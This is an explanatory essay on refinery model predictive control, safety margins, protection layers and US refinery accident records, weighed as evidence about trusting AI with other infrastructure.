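# The refinery control record as evidence about AI-managed infrastructure, and its limits

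## What is the refinery control record, and what is it used to argue?

Since the 1970s, oil refineries have used optimizing software to run hazardous equipment close to its operating limits. The main technique is model predictive control (MPC), in which software uses a model to predict how the plant will respond, calculates the best next adjustments within set limits, and repeats the process every minute or so. Refiners often use the broader term advanced process control (APC), which refers to control above the basic loops. The record of this practice consists of technical papers, vendors' counts of installations, engineers' accounts of keeping the controllers working, and accident statistics. It now supports opposite answers to a newer question, how far to trust artificial intelligence with power grids, data centers and logistics networks.

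### A refinery unit and its controller

A refinery consists of process units, each doing one job on a continuous flow. A crude distillation unit heats crude oil and separates it by boiling point. A fluid catalytic cracking unit uses hot catalyst to break heavy molecules into lighter, more valuable ones. Every unit has limits, such as the temperature above which a heater tube's metal weakens, a compressor's top speed, or the specification the product must meet. A constraint is a limit that engineers set the controller to stay within. A unit's margin is the distance between where it runs and the point at which it fails or must shut down.

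Qin and Badgwell (2003) point out in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* that a unit is often most profitable when run where several constraints meet. A useful controller therefore has to hold the unit near its constraints without crossing them, even as the feed, the weather and the catalyst's condition keep changing.

MPC does this with a model that links the things it can adjust, such as fuel flow, to the things it must look after, such as temperatures and compositions. Refinery models are mostly linear, and engineers fit them to data from step tests, which are deliberate changes to a plant input made to measure the response. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Industry Engagement with Control Research*, contrast this with flight control, where engineers can start from the equations of motion. In Shell's early version of MPC the model for one input and one output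 was a weighted sum of past adjustments:

y(k+j) = s₁·Δu(k+j−1) + s₂·Δu(k+j−2) + … + s_N·u(k+j−N)

Here y(k+j) is the predicted output j steps after the present step k, and Δu is the change in the input at a given step. The coefficients s₁, s₂ and so on are how far the output has moved one step, two steps and so on after a one-unit change in the input. The response has settled by step N, so the last term covers all older input changes.

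Suppose that 1% more fuel raises a furnace's outlet temperature by 1 degree after one minute, 3 degrees after two and 4 degrees from then on. The outlet is at 362 degrees and the upper limit is 370. According to the controller's model, 2% more fuel would eventually bring it to that limit. One minute after the fuel is increased, the thermometer reads 364. An operator looking only at that reading would think there were six degrees to spare, but the controller's prediction already includes the six-degree rise still to come.

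At each step the controller compares the latest measurement with its earlier prediction and shifts its forecasts by the difference. It then searches for the sequence of future moves that minimizes a cost, typically of this form:

cost = Σ q·(predicted output − target)² + Σ r·(input move)²

The weights q and r set the balance between reaching the target quickly and moving the inputs gently. A larger r makes the controller slower but more tolerant of errors in its model. The controller sends only the first move of the sequence to the plant, then repeats the calculation at the next step with new measurements.

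Qin and Badgwell distinguish hard constraints, which the solution to this calculation must never violate, from soft ones, which it may violate for a penalty. All the products in their survey allowed hard limits on the inputs, meaning the valves and flows that the controller moves. Limits on outputs, such as temperatures, were usually soft, because a large disturbance can make it impossible to satisfy every hard limit at once.

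MPC occupies the middle of a stack of control functions. Qin and Badgwell give typical timings for each layer.

| Layer | Typical interval | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Plant-wide optimizer | Day | Sets the most profitable steady operation for the refinery as a whole |
| Unit optimizer | Hour | Works out the best steady state for one unit |
| MPC | Minute | Moves the unit to that state while respecting constraints |
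| Basic control loops | Second | Hold individual flows, pressures, temperatures and levels at their setpoints |

The basic loops mostly use PID control, a simple rule that corrects a valve according to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. MPC usually adjusts the setpoints of these loops, which then move the valves. Before MPC, engineers handled constraints at the same level with a patchwork of PID blocks and switching logic. *A Practical Guide to Dynamic Matrix Control*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes sound instruments and robust safety mechanisms as the foundation for any supervisory controller. The most important of these mechanisms is the safety instrumented system, which uses separate sensors, logic and valves to shut a process down regardless of what the ordinary controller is doing.

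### From one refinery to several thousand controllers

Shell first applied its version, dynamic matrix control (DMC), in 1973. Its inventor, Charles Cutler, was trapped in a Shell refinery for weeks by a strike and used the time to try his untested theory on the plant, according to *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (2025), a collection of his early writings. Shell kept the method a trade secret for the rest of the decade.

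The first published account came from a separate group, Jacques Richalet and colleagues, who in 1976 described applications to a distillation column at a catalytic cracking unit, a power plant's steam generator and a PVC plant. They put the gain from the distillation column at $150,000 a year, from drawing off more of the light product. They explained that steadier control earns little by itself, and that the benefit comes from setting the target closer to the constraint, which steadier control allows. Qin and Badgwell call this the basic economic motivation for MPC, and both of the arguments below start from it.

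Cutler and his colleague Brian Ramaker presented DMC at conferences in 1979 and 1980. Their published algorithm had no constraints. A companion paper by Prett and Gillette added a way to handle constraints for catalytic crackers, with four applications complete and two more in progress. In 1983, Shell engineers rewrote the method so that the optimization explicitly included limits on inputs and outputs. Control Global's *Remembering digital pioneer Charles R. Cutler* reports that Shell had more than 200 DMC implementations by the time Cutler left in 1984 to found his own company. Aspen Technology bought that company in 1996 and now markets a controller from the DMC line as "AI-enabled".

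The best-known measure of how far the technology spread is Qin and Badgwell's survey of vendors, which covers applications through 1999. The vendors reported more than 4,600 applications, over twice the total in a survey five years earlier, but roughly 1,600 of them were not classified by industry. The survey's main table, which Rawlings reproduces in *MPC*, lists 1,985 applications in refining. That is 67% of the classified applications and about 43% of the total. Some of the unclassified applications were Shell's own, and so were probably in refining or petrochemicals too. Vendors decided for themselves what counted as one application, so the total is a rough guide to scale.

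No later industry-wide count seems to have replaced this one, and Samad and colleagues still relied on it in 2020. More recent evidence is expert opinion. Samad and colleagues report a 2018 survey of 66 members of an industry committee at the International Federation of Automatic Control, in which 62% rated MPC's current impact as high, compared with 91% for PID. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, several of whom worked for Honeywell or Saudi Aramco, wrote in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015) that process companies often regard MPC as a required solution. Yokogawa's *Advanced Process Control for the Process Industry* makes the stronger claim that almost all major refinery and petrochemical units have it. Yokogawa sells such systems, but its claim fits the general picture that MPC became normal long ago.

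### What "AI-managed" means elsewhere

AI-managed infrastructure here means infrastructure that people operate with AI, which may act directly or advise a human operator.

On a power grid, one such task is congestion management. When the expected flow would overload a transmission line, operators can pay some generators to produce less and others to produce more. Rerouting the power by switching lines and substation connections can be cheaper, but the many possible combinations make a good sequence hard to find. AspenTech's *The Impact of AI on Utilities* proposes AI for this job. In a data center, cooling software chooses fan speeds and chilled-water temperatures to minimize electricity use while keeping the servers below their temperature limit. In logistics, software can decide how much stock each warehouse holds and when to reorder. The margin in that case is spare stock, and failure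 means an empty shelf or a hospital without a drug.

All of these tasks resemble the refinery problem in outline, because in each one software looks for the cheapest operation that a limit allows. The software may differ a good deal. A typical refinery controller uses a fixed linear model and learns nothing while it runs, and adaptive versions had barely reached the market when Qin and Badgwell wrote. Whether such controllers count as AI is partly a matter of labels. AspenTech includes them when it writes that oil, gas and chemical companies have used "some form of AI" for years. The practice of letting an optimizer work against limits is a more useful basis for comparison than the label.

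### The reassuring argument

Thousands of times over five decades, refiners gave optimizers control of units full of hot, flammable hydrocarbons and had them run those units near their constraints. No visible wave of disasters followed. If optimizing against constraints were dangerous in itself, refineries should have been among the first places where the danger appeared.

The strongest form of the argument also explains how better control could improve safety. When a unit swings widely, operators must keep its average far from the limit, and it may still cross the limit on a bad day. Better control narrows the swings, so the unit can run closer to the limit on average and cross it less often. In a review of control in the process industries, Craig, Aldrich and colleagues (2011) list increased safety margins among the typical results of advanced control in large continuous processes such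 as refining, alongside cost reductions of 10–20% and emission cuts of up to 70%. However, they give no figure for the safety claim and cite no particular study for it.

Gary Rathwell, a plant-automation consultant, makes the case most fully in PERA's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*. He argues that government regulation of AI in plants is impractical because rules take years to write, and unnecessary because industry has spent 50 years learning to operate safely with control technology that most plant staff do not understand well.

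His evidence is a series of projects that he led. In the early 1970s, linear programs planned refinery production and shipping. Errors in the data could be expensive, so experienced schedulers reviewed the results and deleted the outliers. A few years later, nonlinear programs generated gasoline blends that even expert blenders could not judge by eye, so staff tested each one in a laboratory engine before mixing large volumes. The hardest case was a high-pressure polyethylene reactor around 1980. If the model-based control failed, no operator could react fast enough to prevent a release, and such releases were known to break windows a mile away. An emergency stop would probably have destroyed the compressor house and killed everyone inside. The solution was a set of automatic sequences that detected the state of the plant and returned it to safety.

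These cases are good evidence that engineers can contain an optimizer's errors, but weaker evidence that optimizers are safe, since in each case something other than the optimizer caught the fault. The two refinery examples also allowed time for a check before anything physical happened, which minute-by-minute control does not. Rathwell emphasizes knowledge of the plant and its hazards. He adds that AI able to improve itself might "improve" operations in ways nobody intended, and he insists that people keep the ability to maintain safe operation.

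AspenTech, which sells software to both electric utilities and oil and chemical companies, makes a commercial version of the argument. It tells utilities that they can learn from the oil and chemical companies, where engineering knowledge built into the software provides "guardrails". For grids, it also says that human operators will make the final decisions in the near term. That is more cautious than refinery practice, in which MPC sends its moves to the control loops without operator approval. Forbes and colleagues note, however, that operators who do not understand a move may switch the controller off, sometimes for the rest of the shift. Leaving final decisions to operators also makes the refinery record a less direct precedent, because decades of automatic control with separate shutdown equipment provide little evidence of how well a person catches an advisory system's mistakes.

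### The warning argument

People who argue the opposite accept nearly all of this history. They start from the economics that Richalet's group set out in the 1970s, which vendors still advertise. AspenTech's *Aspen DMC3™ Brochure* offers higher throughput through "safely operating closer to constraints". Yokogawa says its customers recover their investment in about 3 to 12 months, and credits the quick return to running units closer to their constraints. On this view, part of the optimizer's profit comes from reducing the margin between operating conditions and those constraints.

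Refineries were a favorable setting for that trade because their controllers acted only once a minute, engineers had tested the equipment step by step, and independent shutdown systems provided backup protection. If companies in that position still ran closer to their operating limits to increase profit, operators of faster, less well understood systems with weaker protection should be expected to do so sooner and go further. The argument does not depend on a refinery disaster having occurred, since a plant with too little safety margin can run for years without incident until a disturbance exceeds that margin.

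This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The premise about profit appears in the industry's own papers and sales material, but the step from refineries to grids and warehouses is not any particular author's published position. The argument also assumes that running closer to its constraints brings a refinery closer to an accident, which the sales material does not establish. A controller moves a unit toward the limits that engineers have entered, and those limits may be well short of the point where real damage occurs. If they are, and if steadier control prevents enough excursions, a refinery can run closer to its constraints without being any closer to an accident.

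## How does an optimizing controller use up margin, and what stops it?

Refiners buy MPC to run units closer to their limits. In the 1970s, Richalet's group attributed MPC's profit to this change, and refiners still describe it in much the same way. In AFPM's *Question 49*, the record of a 2017 panel held by the US refiners' trade association, Darwin Logerot of Prosys Inc. writes that the optimum generally lies at the edges of the acceptable operating range. He compares MPC to "driving at the edge of the ditch without falling in", with profits rising as the unit gets closer to the edge. The added danger depends on how far the unit moves, where engineers set the limit, and what happens beyond it.

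### The arithmetic of a smaller margin

No measurement stays exactly at its setpoint, so engineers place the setpoint some distance inside the limit:

setpoint = limit − z·σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measurement, the typical size of its swings, and z is the number of standard deviations held in reserve. For a lower limit, such as a minimum purity, the minus becomes a plus. If the swings follow a normal distribution, z determines how often the measurement crosses the limit. With a z of 1.96, it does so 2.5% of the time.

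Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, derive the usual rule by requiring that the unit cross its limit as often after a control improvement as before:

(limit − old mean) / old σ = (limit − new mean) / new σ

Both sides equal z, so the reserve shrinks in proportion to the size of the swings, σ. Engineers justifying a project typically assumed advanced control would halve either σ or the variance, σ². Some claimed reductions in σ of up to 90%.

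In this invented example, a unit has an upper limit of 100, variation is normally distributed, and better control cuts the standard deviation from 3 to 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation σ | 3 | 1 |
| Setpoint, with z = 1.96 | 94.1 | 98.0 |
| Chance of exceeding 100 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance of exceeding 100 after an unforeseen rise of 4 | about 26% | about 98% |

The two arrangements look equally safe in ordinary operation. After the rise, the first unit averages 98.1, still within the limit, while the second averages 102.0 and almost never returns below 100.

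MPC would normally correct a lasting rise that its sensors detect, but if a sensor begins to read 4 units low, the resulting rise goes undetected. The controller keeps the reading at 98.0 while the true value is 102.0, and the display still shows a unit exceeding its limit 2.5% of the time. Qin and Badgwell found that most MPC products recognized a sensor fault only when the sensor failed completely, and generally missed bias or drift within the normal range.

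Muske and Finegan also measured the change on a real column separating ethanol from water, with a minimum purity of 74%. When an operator adjusted the column's product flow by hand, purity averaged 79.82%, with a standard deviation of 2.495, and fell below the minimum 4.2% of the time. After an automatic loop took over, purity averaged 74.54%, with a standard deviation of 0.263, and fell below the minimum 4.3% of the time. The gap between average purity and the minimum shrank by about nine-tenths, while the frequency of violations barely changed.

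The same data show how rough the assumption of a normal distribution can be. Under that assumption, the column's reserves would have implied violations about 1% of the time before the change and 2% after it, but the earlier data had two peaks. The formula still predicted the new average closely, at 74.62%, but Muske and Finegan attribute this to the particular shapes of the two distributions and do not expect it to hold generally. The comparison also covered only four hours of the old operation and an hour and a half of the new, too little to reveal much about rare events.

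The formula does not determine how large z should be. Control Global's *Risky Business* treats the choice as economic, with a most profitable percentage of violations and a corresponding number of standard deviations, which is never as high as six. That reasoning suits a purity limit, where a violation means selling a batch cheaply or reprocessing it. For a limit that protects people or equipment, the answer depends on the cost assigned to a rare accident. It also depends on which disturbances the engineers thought of, and these did not include the rise of 4 in the example. According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, the best distance from the constraints depends partly on the type and size of the expected disturbances.

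### Where the limits come from

The limit in the formula is usually set short of the point at which equipment breaks. Control Global's *Justify improved control via process economics* (2025) gives the example of a distillation column with an equipment pressure limit of 38.5. Its engineers choose a working limit of 37.5 and put the setpoint at 35.5, about three standard deviations below the working limit. Better control lets them raise the setpoint, which in this example allows about 25% more vapor flow. This moves the setpoint closer to the working limit, but the working limit stays 1.0 below the equipment limit unless someone moves it.

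Refineries often arrange such limits as nested zones. Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024) describes a scheme in which equipment operated in the innermost zone reaches its full design life. Operating in the next zone may shorten that life but poses no immediate danger, so staff watch the equipment closely. If it reaches the safe operating limit, operators must act at once to bring it back.

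AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a similar classification from the American Petroleum Institute. Crossing a critical limit, such as letting the top of a crude distillation tower become acidic, can cause rapid corrosion, and plants often put an alarm on that limit. Crossing a standard limit does damage over a longer period. For example, more sulfur in the feed speeds up corrosion above 260°C, but staff usually have time to plan a response. In this second case, margin includes the thickness of the metal, which is not restored when the temperature falls.

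The main reason to set an operating limit inside the safety limit is to leave time to respond. AIChE's *People Are a Critical Part of Safe Operations* describes a company that discovered during a hazard review that the last high-level alarms on its flammable-liquid tanks were set at 99% of the tank's height. A tank could have overflowed before anyone had time to act. In a 15-meter tank filling at a meter an hour, the last 1% would take nine minutes to fill, and someone would have to notice the alarm, decide what to do and stop the flow in that time.

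MPC works with the limits people enter. Qin and Badgwell list its objectives in order of importance, with preventing constraint violations first and reaching the economic optimum second. Running the unit right at a limit often satisfies both. Before calculating its moves, almost every MPC product works out the best steady target for the unit. Some use a linear program, in which the objective and the limits are linear and the solution lies at a corner where limits meet. A target on the limit leaves no reserve of z·σ, so someone has to build that reserve into the limit entered.

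If that number is a soft limit, as output limits usually are, the predicted output may exceed it by an amount s, at a price:

predicted output ≤ limit + s, with penalty = w·s²

Because the penalty grows with the square of the violation, small violations are penalized very little. If a controller adds profit and penalties in one sum, each unit beyond the limit earns 2, and w is 5, then the net gain from a violation of size s is 2s − 5s². This is greatest at s = 0.2, so the controller settles slightly past the limit. Qin and Badgwell describe this as a weakness of soft constraints, since all of them are violated to some extent, depending on their weights. A penalty of 5s would avoid the problem in this example, because the penalty on each unit of violation would exceed the profit from it. The controller would then cross the limit only when a disturbance made it unavoidable.

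Hard limits on outputs can make control unstable in processes that first respond in the wrong direction. Two of the products that offer hard limits rank them and drop the least important ones when no solution satisfies them all.

*Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this from a refinery's catalytic cracking unit. Engineers had placed soft limits inside hard ones as a buffer, but had set no hard upper limits on the outputs, so that the controller could always find a solution. At one moment in the data, eight of the 58 soft limits were active, and the unit had already passed one of them.

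The researchers also distinguish the limits in the controller's documentation from those that operators enter temporarily. Operators usually tighten a limit to steady the unit during a disturbance, though they sometimes relax one. If they forget to restore it afterward, the refinery loses profit. The researchers' software ranks the active limits by their effect on profit and recommends restoring the documented values of any that operators have changed. This recovers profit lost through forgetfulness, but the software also counts a limit that an operator has kept tight out of caution as lost profit.

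Most plants give operators wide freedom to change limits, and only a few lock them, according to the advanced-control consultant Boder in *Switching off*. He describes a catalytic cracking unit where operators had gradually narrowed most of the limits until the optimizer had no room to work, which he calls the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* quotes an engineer's complaint that operators' "safety cushion" varies with their knowledge and experience and keeps the process away from its real constraints. In these accounts, the optimizer uses the room available to it, but operators often take some of that room back, for good reasons or bad ones.

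### The barriers behind the controller

An error in the controller can lead to an accident only if several other things also fail. The first checks are inside the controller. Every product in Qin and Badgwell's survey could limit how fast each input moves, in addition to setting hard limits on its range. Two widely used products switch themselves off immediately if they lose a measurement that engineers have marked as critical. If they lose a less important measurement, they use the model's prediction instead and keep running without feedback on that variable.

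Alarms come next, and they depend on an operator, who can change a limit, take over part of the unit or switch the controller off. Boder regards a return to manual control as the normal response to a major disturbance. The engineer quoted by Control Global warns that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move the controls once MPC does it for them, and that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations. An operator may therefore take over at a difficult moment, with little recent practice, on a unit the optimizer has brought close to its limits.

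Hazard-analysis teams can also underestimate slow events. Chemical Processing's *Don't Underestimate Overfilling's Risks* reports that some teams dismiss vessel overfilling because it takes minutes or hours. The slower an event is, the more readily they assume that an operator will deal with it.

If the operator does not act in time, the safety instrumented system should. When the reading from its own sensor crosses a fixed trip point, its logic closes or opens a valve, for example to cut off the fuel to a furnace, without predicting or optimizing anything. Behind it, a relief valve protects against excess pressure. In the simplest type, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure overcomes it, and the released material then flows to a flare or another safe outlet. This valve needs no software or electricity, but it cannot protect a furnace tube that is overheating at normal pressure.

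Engineers estimate the combined effect through layer of protection analysis, a method that multiplies the frequency of an initial fault by the chance that each barrier fails. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British guide, includes an appendix applying it to overflowing tanks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a faulty sensor misleads a controller once every ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system and the relief valve each fail one time in 100:

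0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 accidents a year

That is one accident in a million years, but only if the barriers fail independently. If the alarm and the safety system take their readings from the same faulty sensor as the controller, neither will respond. Only the relief valve is left, and the accident rate with the same equipment is 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or one in 1,000 years, a thousand times higher.

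Shared parts have caused real failures of this kind. *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, a safety notice from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a gasoline overfill in equipment that captures fuel vapor. The overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system, so it failed when that system did. Hydrocarbon Processing explains that a storage tank's level gauge and high-level alarm need separate sensors. Software raises the same problem. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group concerned with safety systems, discusses designs in which one controller runs both the ordinary control code and the safety code. Tools can keep the two logically separate, but demonstrating their independence is harder.

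IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, sets separate requirements for counting the basic control system as a protection layer. Designers can claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for it unless they build and manage it to the standard's full requirements.

Independence matters especially when the ordinary controller is an optimizer, because an optimizer acts on its errors in a consistent direction. If a sensor reads low near a profitable upper limit, the controller calculates that there is unused room and moves the unit into it. A separate sensor and a fixed trip point do not share that error. For the same reason, adding safety to the optimizer's own objective cannot replace a separate system. *Operation Safety of Fluid Catalytic Cracking Process Via Model Predictive Control* (2019) describes a controller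 that includes safety in this way, through a "Safeness Index", applied to a simulation of the refinery unit involved in an accident at Torrance, California. Such a controller may keep a unit away from dangerous conditions it can detect, but it still depends on its own model and measurements.

The operating margin matters even when the barriers are fully independent. Suppose a safety system fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If it is needed once a decade, there is one accident in 1,000 years. If running closer to the trip point means it is needed every year, there is one accident in 100 years.

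### When steadier control is safer

Steadier control can also reduce how often a unit needs its barriers. *Implementing Advanced Process Control for Refineries and Chemical Plants* (Howes, Le Pore and colleagues, 2014) describes a lubricating-oil plant where retuned loops and advanced control removed large oscillations. The plant then ran closer to its constraints, produced more and had fewer upsets. The paper promotes its authors' own software and gives no count of the upsets, but the result is plausible because oscillation can itself push a plant past a limit.

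The formula shows when this benefit outweighs the loss of margin. In the earlier example, suppose that damage begins at 106, six units beyond the operating limit. After the unforeseen rise of 4, the old arrangement has about a 0.4% chance of being above 106 at any moment, and the steadier one less than 0.01%. If damage begins at 102 instead, the chances are about 10% and 50%. In general, the number of standard deviations left before damage is

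z + (gap − shift) / σ

where the gap is the distance from the operating limit to the point of damage. A smaller σ increases this number when the gap is larger than the shift, and reduces it when the shift is larger. Steadier control with a setpoint closer to the limit therefore protects a unit better against moderate surprises and leaves it more exposed to large ones. The calculation assumes that the surprise is the same size in both cases. A better controller might shrink some disturbances, though it could do nothing about a sensor error that it cannot detect.

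A refinery could separate the two effects by making the change in stages. It would first install the better controller and leave the setpoints alone, to measure the effect of steadier control. Some months later it would move the setpoints toward the limits, to measure the effect of the smaller margin. In each period it would count safety system trips, relief valve openings and serious alarms per hour of operation.

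Refiners have had little commercial reason to run a staged trial, since most of the profit comes from the second stage. Hawkins and Hackney, in *Advanced Process Control*, recall that as the field matured, companies often installed controllers without a formal economic analysis because they took the benefits for granted. A staged trial would also have to run for a long time, because a shift large enough to exceed the gap might not occur for years. A few months would be enough to show fewer upsets, since small disturbances happen every day.

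## What does the refinery accident record show?

Because there are no staged trials, most of the public evidence on refinery safety comes from accidents. In the United States, the main sources are a yearly industry count of serious releases and federal investigations of the worst accidents.

### Fifteen years of reported releases

The American Petroleum Institute (API) publishes figures for US refineries from 2011 onward. Companies classify their events under an API standard, Recommended Practice 754, which gives the definitions missing from the yearly summary. An event is an unplanned or uncontrolled release of material from the equipment meant to contain it. It counts as a Tier 1 process safety event, the most serious class, if it has serious consequences, such as a death, an injury that keeps a worker off the job, an official evacuation or a costly fire. It also counts as Tier 1 if the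 amount released within an hour exceeds a threshold, which is lower for more dangerous materials. Tier 2 covers less serious events. The rate is the number of events per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees.

| Year | Refineries reporting | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 1 five-year average | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 75 | 165 | 0.1232 | – | 0.2681 |
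| 2012 | 78 | 106 | 0.0749 | 0.0984 (two years only) | 0.2226 |
| 2015 | 95 | 147 | 0.0952 | 0.0882 | 0.1878 |
| 2016 | 96 | 84 | 0.0548 | 0.0749 | 0.1695 |
| 2020 | 101 | 85 | 0.0612 | 0.0606 | 0.1311 |
| 2024 | 94 | 90 | 0.0654 | 0.0662 | 0.1699 |
| 2025 | 92 | 77 | 0.0574 | 0.0655 | 0.1356 |

(For the 2011 Tier 2 rate, API's own table has 0.2861 and its chart 0.2681. The event counts fit the chart.)

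The yearly Tier 1 rate fell by 53% between 2011 and 2025, but almost three-quarters of that drop came in the first year. API warns that single-year changes are unreliable because events are rare, and prefers the five-year average, which has fallen 33% since 2012. That drop still depends heavily on 2011, because the 2012 starting point averages only two years. The first five-year average to exclude 2011, for 2012 to 2016, was 0.0749, and the latest is only about an eighth lower. The average was lowest in 2020, the latest is 8% higher, and API describes the recent averages as a plateau. The Tier 2 average has followed a similar pattern, falling 34% since 2012 and levelling off recently.

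Chance accounts for much of the year-to-year change in the number of events. If events occur independently, a yearly count of around 80 will typically vary by about nine. The fall from 90 events in 2024 to 77 in 2025 is about as large as the difference chance would typically produce between two such years.

These data can't show whether optimizing controllers make refineries safer. The series starts in 2011, long after MPC became common in refineries, so there is no earlier period to compare. API's table doesn't record whether an optimizer was running when an event began or how close the unit was to a limit. The group of reporting refineries also changed, and its share of US capacity rose from 80% to 94%.

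The accident rate is also hard to interpret because it is calculated per hour worked. Between 2019 and 2020 the number of Tier 1 events fell from 102 to 85, yet the rate barely moved, from 0.0608 to 0.0612, which implies that hours worked also fell by about 17%. A refinery that used automation to run with fewer people would likewise report a higher rate for the same number of releases. A better measure for studying controllers would be events per hour of unit operation, with startups and shutdowns counted separately.

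The series does count against one version of the warning argument. If optimizers had been steadily reducing margins across the industry and smaller margins soon made serious releases more frequent, the rate should have risen, other things being equal, but it did not. The series is much weaker evidence about margins that matter only during a rare, large disturbance, partly because it counts a leak just over the threshold the same as an explosion that kills 15 people.

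### Four investigated accidents

Investigations provide details that the counts leave out. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates chemical releases causing death, serious injury or substantial damage. It makes recommendations but cannot issue fines.

**Texas City, 2005.** On March 23, BP was restarting a unit at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, after maintenance when an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) also describes the accident. Operators had filled a distillation tower with flammable liquid while the valve controlling flow out of its base was closed. They filled it past the range of the level gauge, which was also wrongly calibrated for that liquid. The tower overflowed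 into a drum that vented to the open air, and the vapor ignited. The four critical factors BP's investigators named do not include an advanced controller. They were the release itself, startup procedures and skills, the control of work and siting of trailers, and the design of the vent stack, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*.

**Torrance, 2015.** In a catalytic cracking unit, catalyst circulates between a reactor full of hydrocarbons and a regenerator, where air burns carbon off the catalyst. If the hydrocarbons and air mix, they can explode. On February 18, the cracking unit at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, was on standby when a worn slide valve failed to keep them apart. Hydrocarbons reached the air side and exploded in the equipment that removes dust from the exhaust. Oil & Gas Journal's summary of the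 CSB's final report lists the management failures behind the accident: the refinery had set no safe operating limits or shutdown criteria in advance, and it had reused an earlier departure from procedure without enough analysis. The summary does not mention a controller, and no controller could have kept the unit within limits that had not been set.

**Superior, 2018.** Three years later the reverse happened in Superior, Wisconsin, as Husky Energy shut down its cracking unit for maintenance. Air passed from the regenerator into the hydrocarbon side, and two vessels exploded. Flying metal punctured a tank of hot asphalt, which spread through the refinery and caught fire. The accident injured 36 people, and the city evacuated 2,507 residents. The CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) lists six safety issues, none of which is an optimizing controller.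 The first is safeguards for "transient operation", when a unit is changing from one state to another. The others concern knowledge, management, industry guidance, brittle metal and emergency planning.

The 2022 accident at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, began with a minor problem the evening before. An operator partly closed a valve that drained water from a drum. Water began to spill into the naphtha, a light flammable liquid, when the level gauge read 69%. Before a recent change of gauge, the same level had read as 100%, and nobody had told the operators about the difference. The water upset equipment downstream and raised the pressure until relief valves opened. One of them opened and closed so violently that the vibration broke a drain line, and staff had to shut that unit down. The main crude distillation tower kept running with fewer outlets for its naphtha, and its pressure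 rose above the relief setting 11 times during the day. Managers discussed shutting the tower down but decided against it.

In the early evening of September 20, an operator cut all the light crude from the tower's feed, which caused another upset. The level in the drum rose from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes. To lower the level, operators sent naphtha to a gas plant that was out of service, where it overflowed into a vessel that normally held only fuel gas. Two employees, brothers, opened the vessel to drain the naphtha onto the ground. The vapor ignited and killed them both. Over about 12 hours that day, the control system had produced 3,712 alarms, or one every 12 seconds on average.

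None of the CSB's 37 findings on Toledo mentions MPC or APC. One operator recalled that by the evening "almost everything's in manual". MPC cannot adjust a loop in manual, so if an optimizer had been running on those loops, it had stopped controlling them before the fire.

The agency recommended engineered safeguards against overfilling that do not rely solely on people, such as an interlock that automatically closes the feed valve when a tower's level gets too high. A design team had dropped that safeguard in 2016. An interlock like this has a fixed response to a single condition, so it is much closer to a safety instrumented system than to an optimizer. The recommendation therefore supports separate shutdown equipment but has little bearing on whether optimizers are safe.

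### A margin that people had reduced

The Toledo report also documents a case of a shrinking safety margin. In 2021, BP found that some of the piping around its naphtha heat exchangers had a design pressure of 635 psi, but the relief valve meant to protect it opened only at 680 psi. The operating pressure was also too close to the valve's setting. It sometimes passed 600 psi and was once 620 psi, or 91% of the setting. The valve maker's recommended maximum was 90%.

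The lasting solution was stronger piping, but BP could not fit that work into its 2022 maintenance shutdown, and the next opportunity was in 2027. Instead, it replaced two relief valves with a type that stays tight near its opening pressure, and lowered their settings to 635 psi. This properly protected the piping, but it also reduced the gap between the operating pressure of 620 psi and the valves' opening pressure from 60 psi to 15. BP intended the smaller gap and had chosen the new valves so that the unit could run at up to 98% of their setting.

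One of the new valves opened in August 2022, about a month after the restart. It opened again early on September 20, with the system at about 621 psi. The vibration that broke the drain line came later that morning from a different valve, set at 675 psi, after operators had increased the feed and the pressure had risen further. The small gap therefore only partly explains what happened. Still, the CSB lists piping with a higher pressure rating among the measures that could have kept the system from running so close to the relief settings.

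BP had already seen something similar at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana. Pressure there frequently exceeded 90% of a relief valve's setting, and in 2018 the valve's unstable opening and closing broke a pipe fitting.

These cases support a premise of the warning argument, since a unit running close to its limits had less room to absorb an upset. But the margin at Toledo was small because of the strength of the piping and the maintenance schedule, and the CSB does not attribute it to an optimizer. Margins can shrink for reasons unrelated to MPC, so a comparison of plants with and without MPC would have to account for decisions like those about piping and maintenance.

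### What the timing of accidents can show

Of the four accidents, one happened during a startup, one during a standby, one during a shutdown, and one after a day of upsets. *Tesoro Refinery Fatal Fire and Explosion* (2023), a conference presentation on another refinery disaster, describes a bank of heat exchangers with a long history of fires and leaks during startup. Accidents therefore seem to cluster outside steady operation, but this conclusion rests on a handful of prominent cases rather than a count of all accidents by operating mode.

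The pattern is plausible because operators make many moves by hand during a startup or shutdown, and equipment reaches temperatures and pressures that are rare in normal running. Safeguards designed for normal conditions may not work. These periods are also short, so the hazard per hour is greater than a raw count of accidents suggests. If a unit spent 5% of its time outside steady operation and half of its accidents happened then, its accident rate per hour would be 19 times as high in those periods as during steady operation.

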